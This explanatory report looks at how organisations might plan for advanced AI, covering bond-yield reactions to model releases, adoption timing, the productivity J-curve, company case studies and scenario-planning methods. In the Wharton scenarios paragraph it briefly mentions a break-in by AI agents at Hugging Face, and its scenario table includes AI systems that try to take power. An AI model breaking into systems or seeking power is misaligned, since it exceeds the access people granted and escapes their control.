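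These forecasts run to about the end of 2028. Some AI forecasters think AI may well be able to automate all white-collar work by then. An executive who agreed could still forecast a 0.7% cut by assuming that firms will be slow to use it. However, the survey's single expected figure doesn't show what that executive plans to do if adoption is fast.

Chief executives say they spend little time on long-term issues. PwC's *29th Global CEO Survey* (2026) covered 4,454 of them in 95 countries in autumn 2025. On average, they estimated that they spent 47% of their time on issues with a horizon of under a year and 16% on those more than five years away. PwC didn't ask about time spent on AI specifically. The 16% may be enough if a board or strategy team handles long-range planning.

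### Why fast growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

Anyone who buys a 30-year government bond is making a decision about the 2050s, whether or not they think about AI. The bond's yield is the yearly return to a buyer who holds it until it matures, and it falls when the price rises. If investors expected transformative AI soon, yields should reflect that expectation.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that expecting either a good or a bad outcome from AI would push up long-term interest rates. Someone who expects AI to make them five times richer by 2046 has little reason to go without things today to have more then. They will save less, or borrow against their future income, and borrowers will have to offer higher rates to attract the remaining savers. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone by 2046 has no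 reason to save for that year either.

A standard economic model puts this into one equation for the interest rate after inflation:

r ≈ ρ + p + γg − ½γ²σ²

Here ρ is people's impatience, p is the yearly chance of an event after which money no longer matters, and g is the expected yearly growth in consumption. The number γ describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and σ is their uncertainty about growth. If γ is 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 5% adds six percentage points to the interest rate. A 1% yearly chance of extinction adds one point. Uncertainty lowers the rate, because people save more when they can't tell whether they will be rich or poor.

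When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, in January 2023, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

### Bond yields fell when AI companies released new models

Interest rates depend on much besides AI, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how they changed when news about AI arrived. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Under the simple model, yields should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction. Instead, yields on US government bonds fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of 0.1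 points raises the price of a ten-year bond that makes a single payment at the end by about 1%.

Thirty dates is a small sample, and other news also moves bonds. The economists therefore drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured how yields changed around those. Yields on bonds of five years or more fell further within 15 trading days of a release than chance would usually produce. Over 30 trading days, the result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing many bonds at once. No single release accounts for the pattern, but leaving out certain sets of two or three releases can make it statistically insignificant.

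Forecasts on the site Metaculus give some evidence that AI was the cause. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where users' median date for AGI moved earlier. The median date moved later around the other 13, and the change in yields was small enough to be due to chance.

Taken literally, the simple model implies that each release lowered investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. Alternatively, each release lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction, or of such abundance that money stops mattering, by twice as much. Over 30 releases, that takes about 1.5 points off forecast growth or 2.9 points off the yearly chance. Both are hard to believe. The first would wipe out most of the 1.7% long-run growth that typical US forecasts assume. The second would require investors in 2022 to have put the yearly chance at 2.9% or more, which is about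 a 59% chance of extinction or limitless abundance within 30 years.

Bond prices suggest that a change in perceived extinction risk doesn't fully explain how investors reacted to the releases. Such a change should move the prices of an ordinary bond and an inflation-protected bond due in 2045 in proportion, because both are worthless to an owner who dies before then. But long-dated ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-protected ones around the releases, so investors must also have changed their minds about something else, perhaps long-term inflation.

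### Rival explanations for the fall

Bond yields could also fall while investors expect faster growth, if the people who buy bonds don't expect to share in it. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The gains go mainly to shareholders. People who depend on wages may expect to become poorer, so they want safe savings.

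Ricardo Caballero of MIT proposes a more optimistic version, which Andrews and Farboodi describe. In it, AI makes wealthy households wealthier, and they save more of each extra dollar than other households do. Their savings push interest rates down even if nobody expects living standards to fall.

The third explanation is that faster economic growth makes US government bonds safer, because tax revenue rises much more than public spending and the government is better able to repay its debts. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully priced it in. On that estimate, less than 0.02 points of extra yearly growth could explain a 0.1-point fall in yields. This explanation depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue, but Congress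 cut taxes after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

Andrews and Farboodi also checked the price of insurance against a US default, which should have fallen if US debt had become safer. They found no clear fall, but they looked only at five-year insurance. Share prices, even Nvidia's, showed little unusual movement around the releases, which is some evidence against the two explanations that rely on shareholders getting richer. But share prices vary so much from day to day that a study of 30 releases could easily miss an effect.

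These data can't show which explanation is right, because all of them predict the same fall in yields. The explanations differ over who expects to be richer, and bond prices don't show why people bought the bonds. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would probably need to ask different kinds of household what they expect to earn and spend, both before and after an AI release.

The fall may also depend on which models a researcher counts. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added more open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47 models. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about 0.1 around the open ones, so the overall effect was near zero. AGI forecasts moved similarly around both. Investors may care about who will profit from AI as well as how capable it is, or the release dates may have coincided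 with unrelated news. Andrews and Farboodi report that their result holds when they add Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, but Björkegren's list of open models is longer.

A finance ministry that sees its borrowing costs fall after a model release therefore has little information to plan with. Investors may expect tax revenue to rise or wages to fall, and the ministry would need a very different budget in each case.

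## Why does keeping up with AI tools compete with long-range preparation?

Learning to use the current tools is often a sensible first response to AI, and many of the German tax advisors planned to do so. But it takes time and money that a firm also needs for slower preparations, such as building a reserve, moving into a new line of business or training people for different jobs.

Suppose an accountancy firm of 40 people has one operations manager, who can spare 200 hours a year from daily work. Choosing an AI tool, testing it, training the staff and rewriting the firm's procedures takes 40 hours. If the firm takes on one new tool a year, the manager has 160 hours left to work out who will succeed the senior partners and whether to renew the office lease. Five new tools a year would take up all 200 hours. The manager won't run out of new tools to try, since Andrews and Farboodi's list of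 major AI releases averages about one every five weeks.

Tools also get priority because they produce results sooner. A manager who starts using AI to draft client letters on Monday will know by Friday whether it saves time. If the manager instead trains two payroll clerks to do audit work, the firm may wait years to learn whether the training was worth it, and may never learn if the payroll work doesn't disappear. In the meantime, the accounts will show the cost of the training and no benefit.

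### Exploitation and exploration

Organisational theorists knew about this problem long before today's AI. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes two ways for an organisation to use its resources: exploitation, which is getting better at what it already does, and exploration, which is searching for something different through experiments and risk-taking. An organisation needs both, but time spent on one isn't available for the other.

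March argued that exploration tends to lose out to exploitation because its returns are less certain and arrive later. Exploitation also reinforces itself, because people who get better at an activity earn more from it, do more of it and improve again. An organisation can become so good at an inferior method that it never learns a better one. For example, a translation agency might earn £90,000 a month from a method that could yield £100,000 at best. A new method could yield £150,000, but in the first month the staff would reach only 40% of that, or £60,000. An owner who compares monthly results will keep the old method, although the new one would earn more once the staff got past 60% of its potential.

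Adopting an AI tool can be either exploitation or exploration. An accountancy firm that uses AI to prepare the same tax returns faster is exploiting, even if the software is new. If it uses the software to find out whether small charities would pay for monthly financial advice, it is exploring. A firm can easily mistake exploitation for preparation. March also warned against the opposite error of starting many new things and becoming good at none, which could easily happen to a firm that tries a different tool every month.

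March used a simulation to show how an organisation's knowledge goes out of date. The simulated world consists of 30 facts, and 50 employees start with random beliefs about them. The organisation has its own set of beliefs, which the employees gradually adopt, and it also learns from employees who know more than it does. Eventually everyone agrees, whether or not they are right, and nobody can learn anything more.

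March then gave each fact a 2% chance of changing in every period. The organisation's knowledge improved at first, but later decayed until it was no better than guessing. Knowledge stayed at a moderate level if each employee had a 10% chance per period of leaving and being replaced. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some of them disagreed with the organisation and were right.

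Firms that respond to AI by hiring fewer people, as many UK executives expect to do, will have fewer such newcomers. The simulation probably exaggerates the danger because its employees never observe the world directly, whereas real employees talk to customers and read the news.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a firm can install an AI tool today for 100, in thousands of pounds, and save 10 a month. In six months a successor will arrive that also costs 100 but saves 25 a month. Over 24 months, the firm has three options:

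| Plan | Calculation | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now and keep the tool | 24 × 10 − 100 | 140 |
| Wait for the successor | 18 × 25 − 100 | 350 |
| Adopt both | (6 × 10 − 100) + (18 × 25 − 100) | 310 |

The first tool saves only 60 before the successor replaces it, so it loses 40. Adopting both beats waiting only if using the first tool cuts the cost of installing the second by more than 40. In general, a tool that a firm expects to replace is worth installing if:

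monthly saving × months until replacement + later costs avoided through learning > installation cost

Adapting to today's tools prepares the firm for the future only to the extent that what it learns carries over. Tidier customer records, written procedures and staff who know what kinds of mistakes AI makes should all make the second installation cheaper. But instructions written around one model's quirks, links to one supplier's software, or an employee's certificate in a single product may be worthless within months.

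Firms rarely know when a successor will arrive. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it comes in month six, and otherwise none comes within the two years. A firm that waits in vain can still install the old tool in month six, which yields 80. On average:

- waiting yields 0.5 × 350 + 0.5 × 80 = 215
- adopting now, and switching if the successor comes, yields 0.5 × 310 + 0.5 × 140 = 225

Adopting now is slightly better here. Waiting wins only if the chance of a successor is above 60%.

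Either plan is much better than a 24-month contract that rules out switching, which yields 140 whatever happens. The freedom to switch is worth 225 − 140 = 85. This is an example of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A firm that cares only about the average result should be willing to pay up to 85 more for a contract it can leave.

A firm can also wait too long, and one that always waits for the next tool never saves anything. Suppose the successor is certain to come, and a third tool follows in month 12 that costs 100 and saves 40 a month. Waiting for the third tool yields 380. Installing the second tool in month six and replacing it in month 12 yields 430, because the second tool pays for itself in four months.

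### Rivals can force early adoption

Competition can make early adoption the better choice for each firm. Suppose two firms face the choice in the table, and a firm that adopts early while its rival waits takes customers worth 60 from that rival. If the rival waits, adopting both tools yields 370 and waiting yields 350. If the rival adopts early, adopting both yields 310 and waiting yields 290. Each firm does better by adopting early whatever the other does, so both end up with 310, when they would have had 350 if both had waited.

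*As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) describes an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% of whom said the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the technologies' value. Only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return, though some of the others may still have made money.

Early adopters may also gain less than they hope. March showed that when many organisations compete to be the best, a good average matters less than the chance of an exceptional result. A tool that makes work more reliable helps a firm avoid coming last but can make it less likely to come first. An architecture practice that uses the same AI as 50 rivals might submit fewer bad designs and still win fewer competitions.

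### The productivity J-curve

The tool in the example starts saving money at once. In practice, a firm's productivity often falls after it adopts a new technology and rises above its old level only later. Economists call this the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the graph.

Part of the fall comes from how firms account for retraining staff and redesigning their work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in 2021 that firms record the cost as an everyday expense, although it is an investment. Suppose 100 employees produce £10 million of services a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning how the firm works. Sales fall to £9 million and measured productivity falls by 10%, but the firm also has new procedures that may be worth £1 million or more. According to *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), the three economists calculated that productivity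 in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure after correcting for such hidden investments.

Firms that adopt AI can also become less productive at first. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports this drop among manufacturers that adopted industrial AI, using data collected with the US Census Bureau for 2017 and 2021. These manufacturers also had more unfinished goods in stock, invested in robots and shed workers, which suggests that the technology disrupted production itself.

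Early adopters that survived the initial losses later grew faster on average, but a manager can't know in advance whether their firm will survive. Suppose ten firms with sales of £10 million each adopt AI. Three close, and the other seven grow by 20%. Looking only at the survivors would miss the fall in the ten firms' combined sales from £100 million to £84 million.

The data also predate ChatGPT, and office software may disrupt a firm less than new machinery on a production line. A newer study, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), found signs of a J-curve in profit margins between 2016 and 2025, but no clear one among technology firms. Heavy adopters' higher margins may not be due to AI, since the firms that expected to benefit most may have adopted it most aggressively.

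The J-curve makes early results a poor guide to a tool's value, because a good tool and a useless one can both lose money for the first six months. *The AI Transformation Gap Index* treats this delay in gains as the definitive explanation for why firms see so little return on AI, and bases its estimates on gains that emerge over 24 to 42 months. This is too confident because, as *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) points out, weak early results don't mean that gains will follow.

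Firms that frequently change tools may go through the disruption repeatedly and never reach the gains. Suppose each new tool loses a firm 20 a month for the first six months and then earns it 15 a month. A firm that keeps one tool for two years earns 150 overall. A firm that switches to an equally good tool every six months, and learns nothing that carries over, loses 480 over the same period.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

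Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched a customer-service chatbot in early 2024 and said it did the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. The reversal was small. Ivanova reported that the new scheme had two freelance agents so far, and that Klarna still didn't replace most employees who left. By 2026, according to CX Dive, AI was answering the easy questions and Siemiatkowski described human help as a "VIP experience".

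Klarna still plans to shrink, but without layoffs. Munis (2026), in *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*, reports that Siemiatkowski expects the workforce to fall from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 because about 20% of employees leave each year. If Klarna hired no one, it would fall below 2,000 in about two years, so the plan leaves room to recruit. The company can also slow the decline within months if AI proves less useful than expected, which would be harder after mass redundancies.

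By Klarna's own figures, adopting the chatbot early has paid. In November 2025 the company said the chatbot was doing the work of more than 853 agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). The savings are hard to see in Klarna's accounts, because the total for customer service also includes other operations. That total rose 14%, from $51 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $58 million in the second quarter of 2026, while active customers grew 8% and revenue grew 27% (Klarna, 2026).

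There is also independent evidence that AI can help in customer service. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond in which support staff resolved more issues per hour after their employer introduced an AI assistant. The gains varied by experience and skill. Neither case shows that adopting early was better than waiting. In the table above, the first tool makes a profit, but waiting yields more than twice as much.

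In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because an AI "voice bot" had reduced the number of calls, but it reversed the decision within weeks. According to *WIN*, a Finance Sector Union notice to members, calls were increasing, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that after the union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the bank conceded that workloads had risen and kept the jobs. The bank admitted that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", as quoted in Crozier's *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (2025).

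Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that the bank announced another 172 technology redundancies in September 2026, taking the year's total past 1,000 by the union's count. The bank says more than 500 of the people affected this year have moved into other roles, and it has a A$90 million programme to help employees build skills. It attributes the changes to customer needs, technology and new ways of working, so it is unclear how many of the cuts are due to AI.

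Such reversals are fairly common. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) reports that just under a third of US and Canadian hiring managers who had cut a role mainly because of AI later rehired for the same or a similar one. One of the most common reasons was that AI needed more human oversight than they had expected. The figure comes from Robert Half, a recruitment firm that benefits when companies rehire.

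### If AI spreads gradually, adapting may be enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations, laws and habits change more slowly than the technology. If they are right, continual adaptation may be the best long-range plan. Each year would be similar enough to the last for most learning to carry over, and firms could correct mistakes before they grew.

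Adapting to today's AI tools can also support other preparations. A firm that saves money with these tools can put some of it into a reserve. Adapting also helps a firm keep up with its rivals, and one that falls too far behind may close before any long-range plan matters.

AI's small effects on employment so far are consistent with this view. Faster progress at Anthropic doesn't refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how quickly organisations put AI to use.

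Adaptation fails if change comes abruptly. Suppose an insurer can retrain 5% of its staff each year. It can keep up if AI takes over 4% of the jobs each year, but if AI takes over 40% in one year, retraining everyone affected will take eight years. Change can also be gradual across the economy but sudden for one firm. A translation agency could lose half its income in a week if its largest client switches to AI.

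Even gradual change can be too fast for preparations that take years. Suppose a town depends on a call centre that cuts 10% of its remaining jobs each year, and the council would need eight years to build a business park and attract other employers. If the council waits three years to be sure of the trend, 73% of the jobs will be left when work starts, and 31% when the new employers arrive.

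## How are scenarios for advanced AI built?

A council that can't wait for a trend to become clear can test its plans against several possible futures, but someone first has to decide which futures to describe and in how much detail. Military analysts and oil-company planners developed most of the methods for doing this decades before anyone applied them to AI.

### From nuclear war to oil prices

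Herman Kahn, who studied nuclear war at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, usually gets the credit for inventing scenario planning. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) point out in *Living in the Futures* that Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others developed a form of it in France at the same time. The American planners came to ask how likely each future was, while the French asked what should happen. At the oil company Shell, Ted Newland and Pierre Wack knew both traditions but required only that a scenario be plausible.

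In 1965 Shell introduced a computerised planning system, which looked only six years ahead and got a lot wrong. Around 1970 Wack, then at Shell's French subsidiary, tried Kahn's approach on two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether France would open up its oil market. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that the four resulting futures suggested only obvious and conflicting strategies. Shell's top managers likewise found the company's first global scenarios reasonable but had no idea what to do with them.

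Wack then looked for things that would happen in every scenario. He compared them to the high water that predictably reaches the lower Ganges within days of heavy rain upstream. In all four of Shell's scenarios, for example, Iran's oil reserves would run down quickly relative to its production, so Iran would probably stop expanding production and try to raise prices. By 1973 Shell's planners considered business as usual implausible, and an oil embargo followed within months.

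Shell's scenarios prepared its managers for an oil crisis, though not for its timing. In 1981, while other companies stockpiled oil after the Iran-Iraq war broke out, Shell sold its excess before prices collapsed. But its top managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s, and the company nearly ended the programme at least three times.

This record is easy to exaggerate. The magazine strategy+business credits the scenarios with alerting Shell to the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 oil collapse and the fall of the Soviet Union. But Shell had produced 34 rounds of scenarios and updates by 2013, and most of the futures they described never happened. In one from 1977, called "Carter Miracle", President Carter's moral leadership restored economic confidence. A company that describes so many futures will sometimes get one right by luck. Much of the history also comes from people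 who worked at Shell, including Wack, Wilkinson and Kupers.

### Crossing two uncertainties

The best-known way to build scenarios is to combine the possible outcomes of two uncertainties, as Wack did in France. Many people associate this method with Shell, although Wilkinson and Kupers say it was never central there. Peter Schwartz, a former head of Shell's scenario team, later promoted the method while working as a consultant.

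Suppose a university has to decide in 2027 whether to spend £40 million on a building for 600 law students. The building would open in 2030 and last 40 years. The planners could work through five steps:

1. State the decision and pick a date. They want to know how many students will want a law degree in 2035.
2. List the uncertainties that could change the decision, such as tuition fees, the birth rate and what AI can do.
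3. Choose two that matter a great deal and don't determine each other. The planners pick how much of a junior lawyer's work AI can do, and whether a qualified lawyer must still sign legal advice.
4. Give each uncertainty two very different but believable values, and cross them.
5. Write a short account of how each future came about and what it means for the decision.

The student numbers below are the planners' guesses.

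| | AI does some junior work | AI does nearly all junior work |
|---|---|---|
| **A lawyer must sign** | *Familiar practice:* firms draft with AI and still train juniors. 600 students. | *Fewer juniors:* firms need people to sign, but train half as many. 300 students. |
| **No signature needed** | *Repair work:* clients buy cheap AI advice, much of it wrong, and lawyers sort out the disputes. 700 students. | *Advice without lawyers:* most people ask software. 100 students. |

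The planners probably wouldn't have thought of "repair work" without the grid. Dropping the signature rule increases the number of students if AI is weak and reduces it if AI is strong, so anyone who studied the rule on its own would have missed one of these effects.

The two uncertainties should be as independent as possible. AI's abilities and companies' spending on AI would be a poor pair because they tend to rise together, so two of the four boxes would describe futures that are hard to believe. The university's two uncertainties aren't fully independent either, since lawmakers are more likely to drop the signature rule if AI gives good advice, but that is acceptable as long as all four futures remain possible.

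### Morphological analysis

Two uncertainties are often too few. In morphological analysis, planners list many variables, give each several possible values, and remove the combinations that don't make sense. The number of combinations is:

combinations = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

Here v₁ is the number of values for the first variable, v₂ the number for the second, and so on. The university could use three variables:

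- AI does some, most or nearly all of a junior lawyer's work.
- The law requires a lawyer's signature, or it doesn't.
- Law firms have as many trainees as now, half as many, or almost none.

This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. The planners then compare the values two at a time and reject three pairs:

- AI does only some junior work, and firms have almost no trainees. Nobody would do the rest of the work.
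- A lawyer must sign, and firms have almost no trainees. Firms would run out of people to sign as older lawyers retired.
- AI does nearly all junior work, and firms have as many trainees as now. The trainees would have nothing to do.

The three pairs appear in two, three and two combinations respectively. One combination contains both of the first two pairs, so the planners remove six combinations and keep 12. They group these by the number of trainees, which matters most for the building. Four have as many trainees as now, six have half as many and two have almost none. The planners write one story for each group.

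In both combinations with almost no trainees, the law no longer requires a signature. The university might conclude that its building is fairly safe until the law changes, but that conclusion depends entirely on ruling out the second pair the planners rejected. They may have been wrong to reject it, because firms could probably manage until 2035 with the lawyers they already have.

Published scenario sets use more variables. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, started with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions. One was whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research. Another was whether at least 20 countries, including the US and China, have agreed binding limits on AI development. The centre left out factors it thought were mainly causes or effects of others, such as public backlash or job losses.

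Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers but only 144 pairs of answers, so checking pairs saves work. The centre rejected combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. It then revised the stories with the help of 20 outside experts, none directly affiliated with the AI industry.

Some of the centre's choices are open to question. It rejected a scenario in which the US and China enter an arms race before AI can speed up AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't care enough. But governments often compete over much less powerful technologies. It also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models cause no large-scale misuse, because it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers, not because it thought these futures were unlikely. Readers therefore can't estimate how dangerous open models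 are by counting the scenarios that end badly.

The UK government used a similar method in 2023. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), its planners took two extremes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. They found 13 of these coherent, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. The office rewrote all five scenarios in June 2026 and made job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI.

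With enough variables, even checking pairs is too much work to do by hand. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* describes a study in which Kilian and colleagues used 14 variables, which had 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts about each variable and used a computer to find four scenarios that matched clusters of answers. Those scenarios can only be as reliable as the experts' forecasts.

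### Possible, likely and desirable futures

Scenario writers still differ in the way the Americans, the French and Shell did. The Centre for Future Generations explores a range of futures to help policymakers prepare for each one, and deliberately gives no probabilities.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell one detailed story in *AI 2027* and aim for accuracy. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. Later they added a second, more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises.

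A detailed story gives readers something definite to check, but every added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even a very good forecaster should expect to get some steps wrong.

The date in the title also misled some readers. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the single year its writers thought most likely for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster could give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 15% in 2028, which would leave a 60% chance that it arrives after 2028.

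Most of the same group later described a future to aim for. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. AI companies make their research public, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project recommends this course, which it calls "Plan A", and intends only the later effects as predictions. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* reports that the writers give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening and a full-speed race a 25% to 50% chance. A firm that took the title as a forecast would expect superintelligence ten years later than the writers do without such a deal.

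Writing such a story can also expose problems in a policy. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends trying to write a plausible scenario in which a proposal makes the world better. For example, a minister who wants to retrain a million office workers would have to write down who teaches them, for which jobs, and who pays their rent in the meantime. But a writer who likes the policy may make each step look easier than it would be.

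### How the published sets compare

Some sets of scenarios vary only one factor. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper was written for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. According to The Northlines, its scenarios range from a plateau at about the level of early 2026 to AI that broadly surpasses human abilities.

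Economists can attach numbers to each future. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built a model in which AI takes over a growing share of office and other cognitive work. This raises productivity, but displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company, published the paper. It has three scenarios:

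- With modest change, AI adds less than half a point to US economic growth by 2030 and 0.1 points to unemployment.
- With substantial change, AI makes the economy 8% larger by 2030 and reduces cognitive employment by 4%. The median answers in a survey of US adults fit this scenario.
- With extreme change, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

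*How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts the US economy in January 2030 at $33.6 trillion without AI and $44.4 trillion in its extreme scenario. In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Their total earnings would therefore be about $20 trillion in both cases, even though the economy would be a third larger in the extreme one. A finance ministry that relies on taxing wages would gain almost nothing from the extra growth. A scenario that described "rapid growth and job losses" without figures would probably not have revealed this.

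Growth of 15% is far above the range other economists gave for rapid AI progress, but planners can still test a budget against a future they think unlikely.

Scenarios for businesses focus on what managers can act on. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026), published by the Wharton School, describes different paths AI could take to help business leaders plan. It begins with recent events that point in different directions, including the break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines AI progress with trends in workers' skills. In one scenario, AI improves steadily but workers lack the skills to use it, so only some firms and regions benefit.

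| Set | Purpose | What varies | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations, July 2025 | Help policymakers prepare | Nine yes-or-no questions, mainly about speed and who controls AI | From a plateau to AI systems that try to take power |
| Hobbs and colleagues, February 2026 | Give analysts a baseline | Speed of AI progress | From a stall to AI that surpasses people |
| Government Office for Science, June 2026 | Test UK policies | Six uncertainties | From AI that beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks to AI that beats experts at nearly all |
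| Korinek and colleagues, September 2026 | Estimate economic effects | How fast AI automates work, and how disruptive this is | From slightly faster growth to 15% a year |
| Snyder, November 2026 | Help business leaders plan | The path AI takes to 2030 | Four trajectories |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Predict | Whether AI companies slow down | One story with two endings |
| *AI 2040*, July 2026 | Recommend a policy | How the US responds to the race | From an indefinite halt to a full-speed race |

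### What the sets share and leave out

Nearly all the scenario sets treat the speed of AI progress as a main uncertainty, and none describes a future in which AI hardly matters. The Centre for Future Generations went further in the title of its 2025 press release, *'Business-as-Usual' AI future is Impossible, Warns New Scenario Analysis*, but the centre's *The future of AI* calls futures without disruption only "unlikely". The scenarios can't prove either claim, because the centre chose which futures to write about.

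The sets also aren't independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Hobbs and Docherty, who led the OECD paper, contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, and Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave expert feedback on them. The centre also used *AI 2027* to set an upper limit on computing power.

Most of the scenarios end around 2030, before the medical student would qualify and just as the university's law building would open. The Government Office for Science adds a short outlook to 2040 for each of its scenarios, but warns that outcomes are much more uncertain by then.

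Several plausible futures get little attention. The office acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume people will use AI more as it becomes more capable. But laws, costs or distrust might keep even extremely capable AI out of most workplaces. The office also leaves out any action by the UK government, so that officials can test their own policies against the scenarios. Other planners have to add government action back in. The university's worst case, for example, depends on a change in the law.

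Scenario writers can also easily miss political surprises. When Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) launched *AI 2040*, a reader, Csaba Tóth, pointed out that it omitted a future in which the US government takes over the AI companies. Tóth thought voters might well support a takeover.

Some scenarios are already out of date. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau", progress levels off by late 2026, but by September AI had solved nearly all of the FrontierMath problems. The OECD's scenario in which AI stalls near its early-2026 level is also out of date. AI progress could still slow down, but anyone using these scenarios would need to move the slowdown to a later year. Shell now updates or discards its scenarios as needed, partly because people get attached to familiar ones.

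### Testing one plan against every scenario

A planner can use a set of scenarios to make a decision by asking how the same plan would turn out in each. The Government Office for Science suggests asking, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?"

Suppose the law building needs 400 students to cover its costs. The planners test it against all four futures in their grid. It fails in two of them, and the planners trace the failures to the mock courtrooms and law library, which would be hard to use for anything else. They then test a second plan, a £44 million teaching building that any department can use.

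| Future | Law students | Law building | General teaching building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar practice | 600 | Full | Full, but £4 million dearer |
| Fewer juniors | 300 | Half empty and losing money | Nursing students use the spare rooms |
| Repair work | 700 | Full, with 100 students elsewhere | Full, but £4 million dearer |
| Advice without lawyers | 100 | Nearly empty | Covers its costs only if other subjects grow |

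The second plan is better in two of the four futures, but in the other two it costs slightly more, and the university would regret spending the extra £4 million. The World Economic Forum calls actions worth taking in any future "no-regret" strategies, but few large investments meet that standard. The university may still consider the £4 million a reasonable price for avoiding an empty building.

In the last row, the planners also can't assume that other subjects will fill the rooms. If AI can do nearly all of a junior lawyer's work, it can probably do much of an accountant's too, and fewer students may want to study accountancy. The planners could test a third plan, such as building for 300 students now and keeping the land next door for an extension.

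### Can four stories cover so many variables?

Many people object that a few scenarios can't represent a world in which so many things affect each other. *Traditional business planning doesn't cut it anymore* argues that crossing two uncertainties forces the future into "four tidy boxes", while businesses face overlapping changes in climate, technology, society and politics. Reviewing Kilian and colleagues' 15 million combinations at one minute each would take almost 29 years without a break, and their 14 variables still don't cover everything that could matter.

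Defenders reply that nobody should expect scenarios to cover every case. The Government Office for Science says its own are not exhaustive. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* explains that Wack wanted to change how managers understood the world rather than predict the future. If the university has always assumed that law students will keep coming, one convincing story in which they don't may be enough to make it reconsider the building.

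Having more scenarios can make them harder to use. Shell's planners first wrote six or seven at a time, then three, but managers given three tended to choose the middle one as their best guess. From 1989 the planners usually wrote two, which people could remember and use more easily.

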